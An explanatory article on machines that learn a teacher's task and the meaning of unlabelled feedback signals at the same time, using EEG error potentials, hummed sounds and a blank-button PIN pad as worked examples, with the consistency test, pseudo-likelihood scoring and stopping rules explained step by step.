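# Learning a task while learning what the teacher's signals mean

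## What does it mean to learn from signals whose meaning is unknown?

Learning from unlabelled signals is a machine learning problem in which a machine has to work out which task a person has in mind from that person's reactions to its actions, without being told what the reactions mean. The person is the teacher and the machine is the learner. This problem arises in robotics, where people may want to teach a robot in their own words, and in brain-computer interfaces, which turn recordings of brain activity into commands.

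Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, describe a small experiment that contains every part of the problem. A teacher watches a cursor on a five-by-five grid on a screen and wants it to reach a target square. About every three seconds, the learner moves the cursor, and the teacher silently judges the move as correct if it went towards the target and incorrect if it did not. Electrodes on the teacher's scalp record the brain's response. The learner has no information about which of the 25 squares is the target, and no examples of what this teacher's brain activity looks like after a correct or incorrect move.

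When the learner moves the cursor from the second column to the third, the move is good if the target lies in columns three to five, which hold 15 of the 25 squares, and bad if it lies in the first two columns, which hold the other 10. A clear "correct" from the teacher would therefore rule out 10 targets, and a clear "incorrect" would rule out 15. But the learner receives only a string of voltages. To interpret it, the learner needs earlier recordings sorted into responses to good moves and responses to bad ones, and sorting them requires knowing the target. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*. Grizou compares it to learning the rules of chess from a French speaker when one knows neither chess nor French in *An intriguing AI paradigm*.

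### Brain signals as feedback

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages on the scalp produced by large groups of nerve cells. An error-related potential (ErrP) is a brief pattern in those voltages that follows an event the person perceives as a mistake. People produce this pattern without any training, both when they make a mistake themselves and when they watch another person or a machine make one, so it can serve as feedback on a cursor's moves.

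*Errare machinale est*, a review by Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014), describes the usual shape of the error-related potential. Subtracting the average response to correct events from the average response to errors leaves a positive peak about 200 milliseconds after the person sees the outcome, then a larger negative dip at about 250 milliseconds and a larger positive peak at about 320. Single responses are far noisier than the average, and the decoders in the review typically classify them correctly about 80% of the time. The timing also varies. On the five-by-five grid, Iturrate and colleagues found the main differences at around 400 and 600 milliseconds. Context also affects how detectable the potentials are, but *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control* (Yasuhara and Nambu, 2025) still describes this influence as poorly understood.

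So an engineer cannot simply write down what "incorrect" looks like in a given person's EEG. Someone, or some procedure, has to learn it.

### Calibration and its cost

The usual way out of the circle is calibration. Before real use begins, the experimenter gives the teacher and the software the same target. The cursor makes a prearranged mix of moves, commonly with 20 to 30% errors, and the teacher judges each one. Because the software has the target, it can label every recording "correct" or "incorrect" and train a decoder on the result. After that, the teacher can steer towards a target that the software does not have. Grizou (2019) points out in *The Open Vault Challenge* that the label that matters is the teacher's intention. Calibration obtains this label by telling the teacher what to do.

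Calibrating an ErrP decoder takes 30 to 40 minutes, according to Grizou and colleagues, and the teacher controls nothing during that time. For three people who had earlier gone through conventional calibration on the same grid, Iturrate and colleagues report an average of 417 labelled moves. At one move every 3 to 3.5 seconds, that is 21 to 24 minutes of judging without a break. Some of it may have been unnecessary. When the same researchers trained decoders on growing portions of the recordings from their own eight participants, accuracy levelled off after about 202 moves on average, with a range of 82 to 300 across participants. A fixed calibration period is therefore too long for some people and perhaps too short for others, and the experimenter does not know beforehand which.

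It is less clear how often calibration must be repeated. Iturrate and colleagues write that brain signals drift and differ between tasks and people, so most applications need frequent recalibration. But Chavarriaga and colleagues cite studies in which ErrP decoders worked as well several months after calibration as they had at first. Both can be true if the signals drift only mildly for one person doing one task, and decoders mainly have problems when the task changes. A comparison of three tasks in the same review fits this explanation, since the peaks kept their size and overall shape but came at different times. The case against calibration is therefore strongest for new users and new tasks, and for hospitals or homes where nobody is available to run the session.

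With buttons or a small vocabulary, designers can skip calibration by fixing the meanings themselves, as with the numbers printed on a remote control's keys. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, a survey of teachable systems, see two drawbacks: someone with programming skills has to define the signals for each new task, and teachers cannot use the signals they prefer. Those preferences vary a good deal. According to *Robot Learning from Unlabelled Teaching Signals*, users might express "good" with different languages, words, interjections, gestures or brain signals.

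Self-calibration is the alternative to both. The learner trains its decoder during use, while the task is still unknown.

### The grid in formal terms

Researchers usually describe the grid as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step decisions in reinforcement learning. It consists of

- **states**, here the 25 squares on which the cursor can stand;
- **actions**, here up, down, left, right, and a fifth action that announces "target reached";
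- a **transition rule**, which gives the next state (or the probabilities of the possible next states) for each state and action;
- a **reward**, here positive at the target and zero everywhere else.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Many versions add a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count in the present decision. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward in the long run. On an open grid, following an optimal policy means taking a shortest route to the target and then announcing arrival. In this language, a task is a reward function. The learner can compute the optimal policy for any given target, but it never receives the reward itself, which only the teacher has.

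A signal, written $e$, is whatever the learner observes from the teacher after a move. In the cursor experiment, it is a vector of 57 numbers, drawn from three electrodes between 200 and 800 milliseconds after the move. The signal's meaning, or label $l$, is what it conveys, here "correct" or "incorrect". A decoder is a model that connects signals to meanings, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters. A task hypothesis $\xi$ is one of the tasks that the learner considers possible, of which the grid has 25. The interaction protocol is the convention that fixes what the teacher comments on. It can be written as $p(l \mid s, a, \xi)$, the probability that the teacher gives label $l$ to action $a$ in state $s$ if hypothesis $\xi$ is true. Using a probability allows for mistakes by the teacher, and in their simulations Grizou and colleagues allowed for a teacher who gives the wrong label 10% of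 the time.

If a trained decoder is available, finding the target is an ordinary application of Bayes' rule:

$$p(\xi \mid e, s, a, \theta) \propto p(\xi) \sum_{l} p(e \mid l, \theta)\, p(l \mid s, a, \xi)$$

A target becomes more probable when the signal looks like the label that this target assigns to the move. In the earlier example, the move was a step to the right from the second column. If a decoder that is right 80% of the time reads the signal as "correct", and the teacher never misjudges a move, the probability of each of the 15 targets to the right rises from 4% to about 5.7%, and that of each of the other 10 falls to about 1.4%.

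Now suppose the learner has no decoder, and signals of this kind are equally likely to mean "correct" or "incorrect". A single signal is then equally likely under every target, so all 25 targets stay at 4%. The learner can only make progress by using many signals together, so the first methods look for the target under which the teacher would have used the signals most consistently.

### What is unknown, and what is not

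At the start, both the task and the decoder, which interprets the signals, are unknown, but the machine does not start from nothing. The PIN-entry system in *IFTT-PIN* (McConkey, Ayranci and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this because it was built by adding self-calibration to an existing system.

In the older system, the screen shows the digits 0 to 9, some yellow and some grey, and the user presses a yellow or a grey button to report the colour of the digit they have in mind. The colours change, the user answers again, and after three or four rounds one digit is left. This design assumes that the user wants one of ten digits, that each press means either "yellow" or "grey", that the set of buttons is fixed, that the machine is given the colour of each button, and that the user is consistent, so one button never stands for both colours. IFTT-PIN drops only the assumption that the machine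 is given the colours. Its nine buttons are blank, and users decide in their heads which ones mean yellow. Since at least one button must have each colour, there are 510 possible colourings, and with ten digits there are 5,100 combinations of digit and colouring. With EEG, there are infinitely many possible decoders because their parameters vary continuously.

Grizou and colleagues state the corresponding assumptions for the grid. The learner has a finite list of tasks that includes the true one. Teacher and learner both know the finite set of possible meanings, and the protocol is known. The mapping from signals to meanings is unknown but fixed, and it is learnable, in the sense that a decoder given the right labels could tell the signals apart. The learner can also predict where its actions lead. Iturrate and colleagues add the practical condition that the teacher should not switch targets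 halfway.

Most of these assumptions are reasonable for a cursor on a grid. The most demanding one outside the laboratory is the list of tasks, because it may be hard to write down everything a person could want. Later methods try to do without the list.

### Comments and instructions

In the examples so far, the teacher comments on what the learner has just done. Najar and Chetouani call such comments, like "correct", evaluative feedback. They distinguish it from instructions, like "go left", which concern what the learner should do next. A teacher can also give a correction, rejecting the last action and saying what would have been better.

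The distinction matters because the same sound implies different things under different protocols. Suppose the cursor has just moved right and the teacher utters an unfamiliar word. If the teacher is evaluating, the word means "correct" or "incorrect", depending on which target the learner hypothesizes. If the teacher is instructing, the word names the best next move, which also depends on the hypothesized target, though if the target lies up and to the right, both "up" and "right" would be sensible advice. An instruction can carry more information than a yes or no, but the learner then has more meanings to tell apart, and Grizou and colleagues note that it needs more examples to learn them. For this reason they recommend few labels for brain signals, while spoken teaching can use a larger vocabulary.

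### From some known words to none

*Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models* (Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2011) describes a system that learns the task and the meaning of the teacher's signals together. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain a teacher's behaviour or comments. In *Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a talk on this work, Lopes describes a robot that can move in four directions, pick things up and release them. It has to find out which object the teacher wants moved and where to. The teacher has 16 symbols, and the robot starts out knowing what eight of them mean. The robot uses the known symbols to narrow down the task, and uses the likely task to infer what an unfamiliar symbol meant when the teacher used it. In one example, the robot hears the unknown word "AgarraVer". If one assumes a particular task and a particular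 way of giving feedback, the word has to mean "Grasp1", one of the robot's actions.

The known half of the vocabulary was a kind of calibration done in advance. Jonathan Grizou, Manuel Lopes and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer removed it in 2013. Their robot arranged cubes into a configuration that the teacher had in mind, and the teacher responded to its actions by voice. The signals were now sounds instead of ready-made symbols, and the robot was not given the meaning of any of them. Grizou explains that a teacher could say "dog" for correct and "cat" for incorrect as effectively as "yes" and "no". The group's 2014 papers applied the method to EEG.

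These systems differ in what they assume is known, and the later ones are not simply more general. In Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer's system, the protocol was unknown too, so the robot had to work out whether the teacher was evaluating or instructing, whereas the 2014 grid method fixes the protocol beforehand. The later work used no signals with known meanings, but it relied more on the learner's information about the task. Grizou's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames* (2014), states that the robot must have a limited set of task hypotheses that includes the task the teacher wants.

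## How can a machine find the task before it knows what any signal means?

Grizou's self-calibrating interfaces rely on the fact that someone who uses a button to mean "yellow" usually keeps using it that way. For every task the person might have in mind, the machine works out what each signal so far would have to mean. Under the consistency principle, it discards a task as soon as that task would require one signal to have two meanings. The principle is easiest to see in the PIN-entry interface, because the machine always registers exactly which button the user pressed, and the only thing unknown about the button is its colour.

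The procedure combines two ordinary methods, elimination and calibration. *Interactive introduction to self-calibrating interfaces* (2022) similarly introduces it by starting with an interface that has preset meanings and removing the constraints one by one.

### Elimination and calibration

The older system, from *A PIN-entry method resilient against shoulder surfing* (Roth, Richter and Freidinger, 2004), works by elimination. Each press on the yellow or grey button removes the digits of the other colour, and the machine then recolours the digits to split those that remain. The candidates go from ten to five, then to two or three, and finally to one. A four-digit PIN takes 12 to 16 presses in McConkey and colleagues' version.

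Suppose the two buttons are blank and the user has privately decided which is which. The designer can add a calibration step in which the machine prompts the user to enter a particular digit, say 0. If the 0 is yellow when the user presses the left button, then left means yellow. A single press is enough to identify both buttons, because there is one for each colour. With nine blank buttons, the user has to try every button they plan to use. After calibration, elimination works as before.

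Both procedures rely on the fact that each press connects a digit to a button through the colour on the screen, which the machine always records. The machine can narrow down the digit if it also has the button's colour, or fill in the button's colour if it has the digit.

### One calibration for every digit

In self-calibration, the machine knows neither the digit nor what the buttons mean. It runs the calibration step on the user's presses ten times, once as if the user had been entering 0, once as if they had been entering 1, and so on. Grizou describes this as building a separate dataset for each hypothesis, with the same signals but different labels. Nine of the ten calibrations assume the wrong digit, and sooner or later each of them implies that one button has meant both colours.

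An example with four digits and two buttons shows this. The user wants to enter 1 and has decided that left means yellow and right means grey. The last four columns of the table, one for each digit, show what each press would mean if the user were entering that digit.

| Round | Colours on the screen | Press | If 1 | If 2 | If 3 | If 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 yellow; 3, 4 grey | left | left = yellow | left = yellow | left = grey | left = grey |
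| 2 | 1, 3 yellow; 2, 4 grey | left | left = yellow | left = grey, **discard** | left = yellow, **discard** | left = grey |
| 3 | 1, 4 grey | right | right = grey | – | – | right = grey |
| 4 | 1 grey; 4 yellow | right | right = grey | – | – | right = yellow, **discard** |

After the first press, every digit is still possible. The second press rules out 2 and 3, because a user entering either of them would have pressed left once for yellow and once for grey. If the machine had known that left meant yellow, the first press would have left 1 and 2, and the second would have left only 1. Without knowing that, it can't rule out 4, because a user entering 4 who had decided that left means grey would have made the same two presses.

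Digits 1 and 4 have had opposite colours in both rounds, and they would stay tied for as long as the screen kept them opposite. Round 3 therefore shows them in the same colour. If the meanings of the buttons were known, the user's answer could not favour either digit. Here, a press on the left button would have ruled out 1, because left would have meant both yellow and grey if the digit were 1. The user instead presses right for the first time, which contradicts no earlier press. In round 4 the two digits have different colours and the user presses right again, which rules out 4.

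The machine could have stopped one round earlier, after round 3, if it had also assumed that every user has a button for each colour. Under hypothesis 4, the first three rounds imply that left and right both mean grey, which leaves the user no way to report yellow. The assumption would therefore rule out hypothesis 4. McConkey and colleagues do require at least one button of each colour, but their published pseudocode checks only for a button with two colours, so it would need the fourth round.

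With the extra assumption, not being told the colours adds only one press to the minimum. Four digits and two possible colourings make eight combinations, and each press of one of two buttons can at best halve them, so the machine needs at least three presses, compared with two when the colours are known. For all ten digits there are 20 combinations, and the minimum in the worst case rises from four presses to five.

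### Why the machine need not list the colourings

Each of the nine blank buttons can be yellow or grey, which gives $2^9 = 512$ colourings, or 510 after excluding the two in which every button has the same colour. A program could list all 5,100 combinations of a digit and a colouring and eliminate those that do not fit the user's presses. This takes little computation for nine buttons, but each added button roughly doubles the list.

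The first press shows why the machine does not need to track every combination separately. Whichever button the user presses, exactly half of the combinations survive, which leaves 255 colourings for each of the ten digits, or 2,550 in total. For any one digit, all 255 give the pressed button the same colour and differ only in the colours of the other buttons. So the machine can store one fact for each digit, such as "if the digit is 3, the top-left button is grey", and leave the rest blank until the user presses another button. The whole record fits in a grid of ten digits by nine buttons.

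In *Open Vault Challenge*, a set of online puzzles based on the interface, Grizou gives the same advice in a clue for people who are stuck, telling them to make hypotheses about the digit but not about the colours. What the colours mean follows from the digit, so searching over digits covers both.

The test itself is short. Let $H_N^{d,b}$ be the set of colours that digit $d$ had in those of the first $N$ rounds in which the user pressed button $b$. Digit $d$ remains possible as long as

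$$|H_N^{d,b}| \le 1 \quad \text{for every button } b.$$

When only one digit passes, the machine takes it to be the user's digit, and the sets $H_N^{d,b}$ for that digit give the colours of all the buttons the user has pressed.

In this version of the test, one wrong press can permanently rule out the right digit. The test also needs signals that repeat exactly, as button presses do. Two recordings of the same word or brain response always differ, so a classifier has to measure how consistent the labels are.

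### How the user's habits and the colours affect speed

Having nine buttons does not make the computation harder, but it can make the interaction longer. The first press of a button cannot rule out any digit, because there is no earlier press of that button for it to contradict. A user who picks a new button every time can therefore make nine presses without eliminating a digit. In an illustration by McConkey and colleagues with nine buttons and four candidate digits, two digits are still possible after four presses, and it takes eight presses to leave one.

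People seem to discover this for themselves. McConkey and colleagues had 24 participants use the interface on three days over three weeks. Many began by using all nine buttons, but by the last session most had cut down to two or three. The researchers take this as a sign that participants wanted to be faster.

The machine also has some control over speed because it chooses the colours. The older system used a sequence of colours fixed in advance. McConkey and colleagues choose each new pattern from the history of presses, using a planning method that Grizou and colleagues developed for the 2014 grid experiments, to separate the remaining digits as soon as possible. They also require five yellow and five grey digits in every round.

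### The second digit

Once the machine has identified the first digit, it can label every press that led to it. In the worked example, the four presses meant yellow, yellow, grey and grey. The machine now has the kind of labelled signals a calibration session would have produced, and the user has entered a digit while producing them.

Now that left is known to be yellow and right grey, ordinary elimination finds a second digit out of four in two presses instead of three or four. With nine buttons, some may still be blank after the first digit, so McConkey and colleagues' interface uses both kinds of reasoning at once. A press on a button with a known colour removes all the digits of the other colour, and a press on a blank button goes into the record for each remaining digit, as before. The interface also displays the colours it has worked out, so the user can watch the blank buttons fill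 in while entering a PIN.

This assumes that the user keeps the same colours from one digit to the next. The user can change them between PINs if the machine starts again with blank buttons.

### Hiding a PIN from onlookers

Looking over someone's shoulder to learn their PIN is called shoulder surfing. Roth, Richter and Freidinger designed the coloured buttons to make this harder, since the user never touches the digit itself. Blank buttons make it harder still, because an onlooker sees which button the user pressed but not what it meant.

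The machine is in the same position, yet it finds the PIN. Anyone who films both the screen and the user's fingers has all the information the machine has. Grizou turned this into the Open Vault Challenge, a demonstration for a 2019 artificial intelligence conference. The vault was a 40-centimetre cube of wood and acrylic with a chocolate egg inside. Grizou would enter the four-digit PIN in public as often as anyone asked, and participants could record him and try to work it out. The early levels have coloured buttons and the fourth has blank ones. In later levels the user clicks on arbitrary points on the screen, and Grizou also planned a version with spoken words. Grizou reports that students spent many hours on the challenge, which suggests that the reasoning is hard for people to discover. However, the challenge was a teaching exercise and did not measure security.

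McConkey and colleagues measured this with the same 24 participants, aged 18 to 24, who played the attackers. They watched videos with a clear view of someone entering PINs, and could pause and rewind. They read more than 71 digits a minute with an ordinary keypad, but only 1.03 with coloured buttons. With blank buttons, only two people decoded any digits in the five minutes allowed, so the researchers gave seven of the participants a full hour. These seven averaged 0.12 digits a minute, or about one every eight minutes.

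The researchers conclude that blank buttons slow an attacker down by a factor of about 8.5 compared with coloured ones. The exact factor is uncertain because it compares a three-minute test of all the participants with a one-hour test of seven, whose results varied widely. It also comes from people working by hand. Most of them listed the yellow and grey digits for each press, waited for a button to be pressed again and looked for a digit whose colour had stayed the same, which is the consistency test done on paper. Once they had one digit, they could work out the buttons' colours and find the rest of the PIN more easily, just as the machine does. A program could do all of this at once. McConkey and colleagues print the full procedure in 31 lines, and an attacker who entered the colours and presses from a video into it would have the PIN after as many presses as the interface needs.

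Blank buttons give useful protection against a person who is watching, but very little against a camera combined with a computer. Kwon and Hong (2015), in *Analysis and Improvement of a PIN-Entry Method Resilient to Shoulder-Surfing*, list both as threats to PIN entry. To stop the camera, the designer has to keep some information out of the recording. McConkey and colleagues suggest glasses that show the digits' colours only to the user. They also mention an idea from the 2004 paper, in which the user's answers only narrow the possibilities to a small set that contains the right PIN, so an attacker with a perfect recording would still have to guess from that set.

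The added protection makes entering a PIN slower. By the last session, it took an average of 38 seconds with blank buttons, compared with 24 seconds with coloured ones and 1.4 seconds on an ordinary keypad. Participants had sped up from 6.3 to 7.9 digits a minute since the first day, and the error rates of the three methods did not differ significantly. But they gave the blank buttons a usability score of 58 out of 100, compared with 80 for the coloured buttons and a typical average of about 68. McConkey and colleagues think the method might suit occasional, sensitive uses such as opening a banking app. They built it mainly to let people experience self-calibration, and they write that its best application has yet to be invented.

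## How does this work with noisy signals such as speech or brain activity?

The consistency test for blank buttons cannot be applied directly to speech or brain activity, because no two recordings are identical. If every recording counts as a new signal, no task can imply that one signal had two meanings. The machine could treat similar recordings as the same signal, but how similar they must be depends on which differences matter to the teacher, and the machine has not learned that yet.

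*Interactive introduction to self-calibrating interfaces* illustrates the problem with a PIN pad that has no buttons. The user privately decides which regions of a blank square mean yellow and which mean grey, then clicks anywhere in the region for the colour they want. The machine colours every click ten times, each time assuming the user is entering a different digit. If the user is entering a 5, the colours based on 5 form separate yellow and grey regions, while those based on other digits are mixed together. To find the digit whose colours are easiest to tell apart, the machine trains a classifier for each digit and measures how well it predicts the colours of clicks left out of its training. Finding the first digit usually takes 10 to 20 clicks.

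Labelling the clicks once per digit works even if the clicks don't form a separate cluster for each colour. The user might click all over one central area and divide it with an imaginary diagonal line, so that there is only one cluster. Or the clicks might form a left and a right cluster when the user's rule is that the top half means yellow. Sorting the clicks into two clusters first and then working out which one is yellow would fail in both cases. Labelling once per digit needs only a boundary that a classifier could learn from correct labels, which in practice means that the user's rule must be fairly simple.

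### Turning signals into numbers

A click is already a pair of numbers, but software has to convert other signals into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a feature vector. In the cursor experiment, Iturrate and colleagues took 256 measurements a second from each electrode, filtered out frequencies outside 1 to 10 hertz and kept every eighth measurement. This left 19 numbers for each of the three electrodes.

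For speech and other sounds, Grizou's demonstration uses a neural network, trained on everyday noises, that turns one second of audio into 128 numbers. The program cuts each three-second recording into 21 overlapping windows, compresses the network's output for each window to two dimensions and averages the results, so each word becomes a point on a map. This discards a lot of information, but the machine needs fewer words to find a digit when there are fewer dimensions. Grizou calls the procedure a hack and recommends thorough testing before anyone uses something similar where mistakes matter.

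### Six signals and two possible targets

A small example shows what the labels do. A cursor moves along a corridor of seven squares, like the one *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) uses to introduce its method. The teacher wants the cursor to reach square 7, at the right end. The learner considers only two targets, square 7 and square 4. After each move the teacher hums, low for "correct" and high for "incorrect". The learner measures the pitch on a scale from 0 to 10, but doesn't know what low and high mean.

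| Move | Pitch | Label if the target is 7 | Label if the target is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 2 | correct | correct |
| 4 to 5 | 1 | correct | incorrect |
| 5 to 4 | 8 | incorrect | correct |
| 4 to 3 | 7 | incorrect | incorrect |
| 3 to 4 | 3 | correct | correct |
| 4 to 3 | 9 | incorrect | incorrect |

If the target is 7, the "correct" pitches are 1, 2 and 3 and the "incorrect" ones are 7, 8 and 9. Any dividing line between 3 and 7 separates them. If the target is 4, the "correct" pitches are 2, 3 and 8 and the "incorrect" ones are 1, 7 and 9, and no single dividing line gets more than four of the six right. The two targets disagree about only two moves, but that is enough to mix the classes. (Square 1 would be a harder rival, because it would reverse all six labels and leave the classes just as well separated.)

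### The starting point: a known decoder

Grizou and colleagues turn this comparison into an algorithm in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*. They begin with the case in which the decoder's parameters $\theta$ are known, so the learner can apply Bayes' rule after every signal, as in the cursor example. The interaction protocol includes an allowance for mistakes by the teacher:

$$p(\text{correct} \mid s, a, \xi) = \begin{cases} 1-\alpha & \text{if } a \text{ is the best action in } s \text{ for task } \xi \\ \alpha & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

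The error rate $\alpha$ is set to 0.1, which limits how much the learner can conclude from one signal. Even a signal that is unmistakably a "correct" can shift the odds between two tasks by at most a factor of nine (0.9/0.1), because the teacher may have misjudged the move.

### Why the standard extensions fell short

When $\theta$ is also unknown, the joint probability of the task and the decoder has no closed-form solution. Because the teacher may make mistakes, each signal could carry either label under any task, so an exact calculation for 100 signals would have to sum over about $10^{30}$ possible labellings.

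A second option is joint maximisation, which means finding the pair of task and decoder that makes the recorded signals most likely. Grizou and colleagues expect this to fail for two reasons. First, many tasks share most of their labels. On the five-by-five grid, for example, neighbouring targets give different labels to only 10 of the 80 possible moves between squares. Second, when the two kinds of signal overlap, the decoders fitted under different tasks hardly differ.

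They also tried a third option, the marginal likelihood, which averages over all possible decoders instead of choosing the best. This can be done if the teacher never errs, because each possible task then determines all the labels. Under their Gaussian assumptions, the result depends only on the total spread of each class, measured by the trace of its covariance matrix (the sum of the variances of all the features). In tests with artificial signals and real EEG, this was not enough to find the task when the classes overlapped.

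The difference can be very small. Suppose that each of 34 features has a variance of 1 within a class, and that the two classes differ in only one feature, by one standard deviation. With the right labels, the total spread of each class is 34. If the labels from a neighbouring target are wrong one time in eight, equally often in both directions, the spread rises to about 34.11. Chance variation in a few dozen signals can easily hide this difference of about a third of one percent.

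### Scoring each signal with the others

Grizou and colleagues instead test how well a decoder predicts signals that it was not trained on. For each task, the learner

1. labels the whole history as that task implies;
2. sets one signal aside and fits a Gaussian distribution to each class of the remaining signals;
3. computes how probable the signal set aside is, given its label;
4. repeats this for every signal and multiplies the results.

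Testing on new signals matters because a decoder with few training examples can fit almost any labels. A flat boundary in 34 dimensions can generally separate any 35 points, whatever their labels. With 35 EEG signals, each 34-dimensional, a decoder could therefore separate its training data perfectly under every task, including the wrong ones.

The product is a pseudo-likelihood:

$$P(D_M \mid \xi) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{M} \sum_{l_c} \sum_{l} p(e_i \mid l_c, \theta_{-i})\; p(l_c \mid l, \theta_{-i})\; p(l \mid s_i, a_i, \xi)$$

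$D_M$ is the history of states, actions and signals up to step $M$, and $\theta_{-i}$ is the decoder fitted to all the signals except signal $i$. The left-hand factor is the probability of the signal within a class. The middle factor comes from the decoder's confusion matrix, a table of how often it classifies signals labelled $l$ as $l_c$. The right-hand factor gives the label that the task implies, allowing for teacher errors.

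The confusion matrix reduces the weight of labels that the decoder cannot reliably recover. Suppose a task labels a signal "correct" and its decoder recovers labels 80% of the time. The "correct" class then gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and "incorrect" gets 0.26. If the decoder is no better than chance, both weights are 0.5 and the label makes no difference. Iturrate and colleagues left this factor out of their 2015 version, so its weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

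It is a *pseudo*-likelihood because the decoders that score each signal are trained on all the others, whereas a true likelihood would use only the signals before it. The factors are therefore not independent pieces of evidence.

### Allowing for poorly known classes

After a few signals, the learner has only rough estimates of the mean and spread of the Gaussian for each class. If it treats these estimates as exact, it becomes certain too quickly. Iturrate and colleagues found that a few unusual signals, such as those from a teacher's mistakes, can then have too much influence.

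Both papers therefore average over all the means and covariances that could have produced the class, weighted by their plausibility. They start from a Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when one has no prior information about the parameters. The average is a Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped like a Gaussian but gives more probability to values far from the centre:

$$p(e \mid l) = t_{n-d}\!\left(e \;\middle|\; \mu_l,\; \frac{n+1}{n(n-d)}\, S_l\right)$$

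In the textbook form of this result, $n$ is the number of signals in class $l$, $d$ is the number of features, $\mu_l$ is the class mean and $S_l$ is the sum of squared deviations from it (a matrix when $d$ is above 1). The papers call $S_l$ the covariance, but using a covariance there would make the distribution too narrow. The subscript $n-d$ is the number of degrees of freedom. The distribution has heavy tails when this number is small and approaches a Gaussian as signals accumulate.

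In the corridor example, if the target is 4, the pitch of 8 counts as "correct", and the other two "correct" pitches are 2 and 3. A Gaussian fitted to those two has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and gives the pitch of 8 a probability density of about $4 \times 10^{-27}$. The Student-t gives it 0.009, which still counts against target 4 but accounts for the uncertainty in estimating a class's spread from only two examples.

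Estimation is harder with many features, because a covariance matrix for 34 features has 595 separate entries, far too many to estimate from a few dozen signals. Grizou and colleagues therefore use shrinkage, which here means averaging the estimated matrix with a simple one that has the same variance for every feature and no correlations. The formula also requires $n$ to be larger than $d$. They begin scoring after $d + 10$ signals, or 44 for their EEG data, which is enough only if $n$ counts both classes together. If $n$ counted each class separately, as in the textbook, each class would need at least 35 signals.

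### The scores in the corridor

The next table gives the factor each signal contributes, using the Student-t formula with a separate count for each class and without the confusion matrix. The example uses six signals to keep the arithmetic short, though Grizou and colleagues would wait for more.

| Pitch | Score if the target is 7 | Score if the target is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.166 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.015 |
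| 8 | 0.166 | 0.014 |
| 7 | 0.084 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.084 | 0.054 |
| 9 | 0.083 | 0.033 |

Multiplying the values in each column gives about $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ for target 7 and $7.7 \times 10^{-10}$ for target 4, a ratio of about 1,700. The largest differences come from pitches 1 and 8, the two signals that the targets label differently. But target 4 also scores worse on the four signals that both targets label the same way, because the two wrong labels spread out both of its classes.

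Simpler measures of separation give the same answer here. *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures the overlap of two distributions from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). For Gaussians fitted to the six pitches, it is about 0.001 if the target is 7 and 0.96 if the target is 4. The researchers chose it because cross-validation, which tests on data left out of training, is slow and gives unreliable estimates when there are few signals. They replaced the coefficient in their next paper, and Iturrate and colleagues later attributed failures of the earlier method to overconfident estimates.

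*UMM* (2023) uses a still simpler measure for spellers, in which a person selects letters by attending to them while symbols flash on a screen. For each letter, the method assumes that the person wants it and sorts the brain responses into those that followed a flash of that letter and the rest. It then selects the letter for which the two group averages are furthest apart. In the corridor, the group averages are 6 apart for target 7 and 1.3 apart for target 4.

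### Deciding when to stop

Scores like $10^{-6}$ mean little on their own, because they depend on the number of signals and on how noisy the teacher's signals are. Grizou and colleagues therefore compare each task with every other task in turn and keep the least favourable result:

$$W^{\xi_t} = \min_{x \neq t} \frac{P(D_M \mid \xi_t)}{P(D_M \mid \xi_t) + P(D_M \mid \xi_x)}$$

The learner accepts task $\xi_t$ when $W^{\xi_t}$ rises above a threshold $\beta$ of 0.9. The leading task must therefore score more than nine times as high as the runner-up. In the corridor, $W$ for target 7 is 0.9994, which is above the threshold.

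The rule compares the leading task's score only with that of its closest rival, so a threshold of 0.9 does not mean that the accepted task is 90% likely to be right. If one target on the grid scored nine times as high as each of the other 24, it would reach the threshold with only 27% of the total score. *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* uses a stricter rule, which divides each target's score by the total for all targets and requires a share of 0.99. Even this share is not a true probability, because the factors in the pseudo-likelihood are not independent. The threshold therefore has to be judged by how often it leads to mistakes in practice.

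Unlike calibration, such a rule doesn't require anyone to fix the number of signals beforehand. The learner reaches the threshold sooner when the teacher's signals are clearer. It can also stop before it has a good decoder, since it only needs to tell the tasks apart.

### Relabelling the past

Once the learner accepts a task, it moves the cursor to the target and prepares for the next task. The accepted task implies a label for every past signal, and the learner copies these labels into the histories of all 25 hypotheses. In the corridor, both hypotheses would now label signals 1, 2 and 3 "correct" and 7, 8 and 9 "incorrect". The task scores reset to equal values, but the next hum near 2 is already strong evidence of "correct".

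A decoder trained once on these labels and then left fixed, as after a calibration session, could misread later signals. *Interactive introduction to self-calibrating interfaces* gives an example. A user enters the PIN 2020 by clicking in a square that they have mentally divided into three strips, with yellow on the left, grey in the middle and yellow on the right. While entering the first 2, the user never clicks in the right strip. A decoder trained then would probably treat that strip as grey, because it lies beyond the grey clicks. If the user next enters 0 using the middle and right strips, the fixed decoder would misread every click on the right.

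The self-calibrating version keeps the old labels but still labels new clicks once for each digit. The histories are identical just after the first digit and then diverge again. In the example, five new clicks are enough to identify the 0 and show that the right strip means yellow. When the hypotheses share hundreds of labelled signals, one more signal hardly changes any decoder, and the method behaves almost like a calibrated system.

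The system in *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* had to change methods after the first target because most signals by then had the same labels under every hypothesis, so the overlap between classes responded only slowly to new signals. It switched to ordinary Bayesian updating with a decoder for each target. These decoders could follow slight changes in the EEG, and the researchers kept only the last 250 signals to help the system cope with drastic changes. The pseudo-likelihood works for both the first target and later ones.

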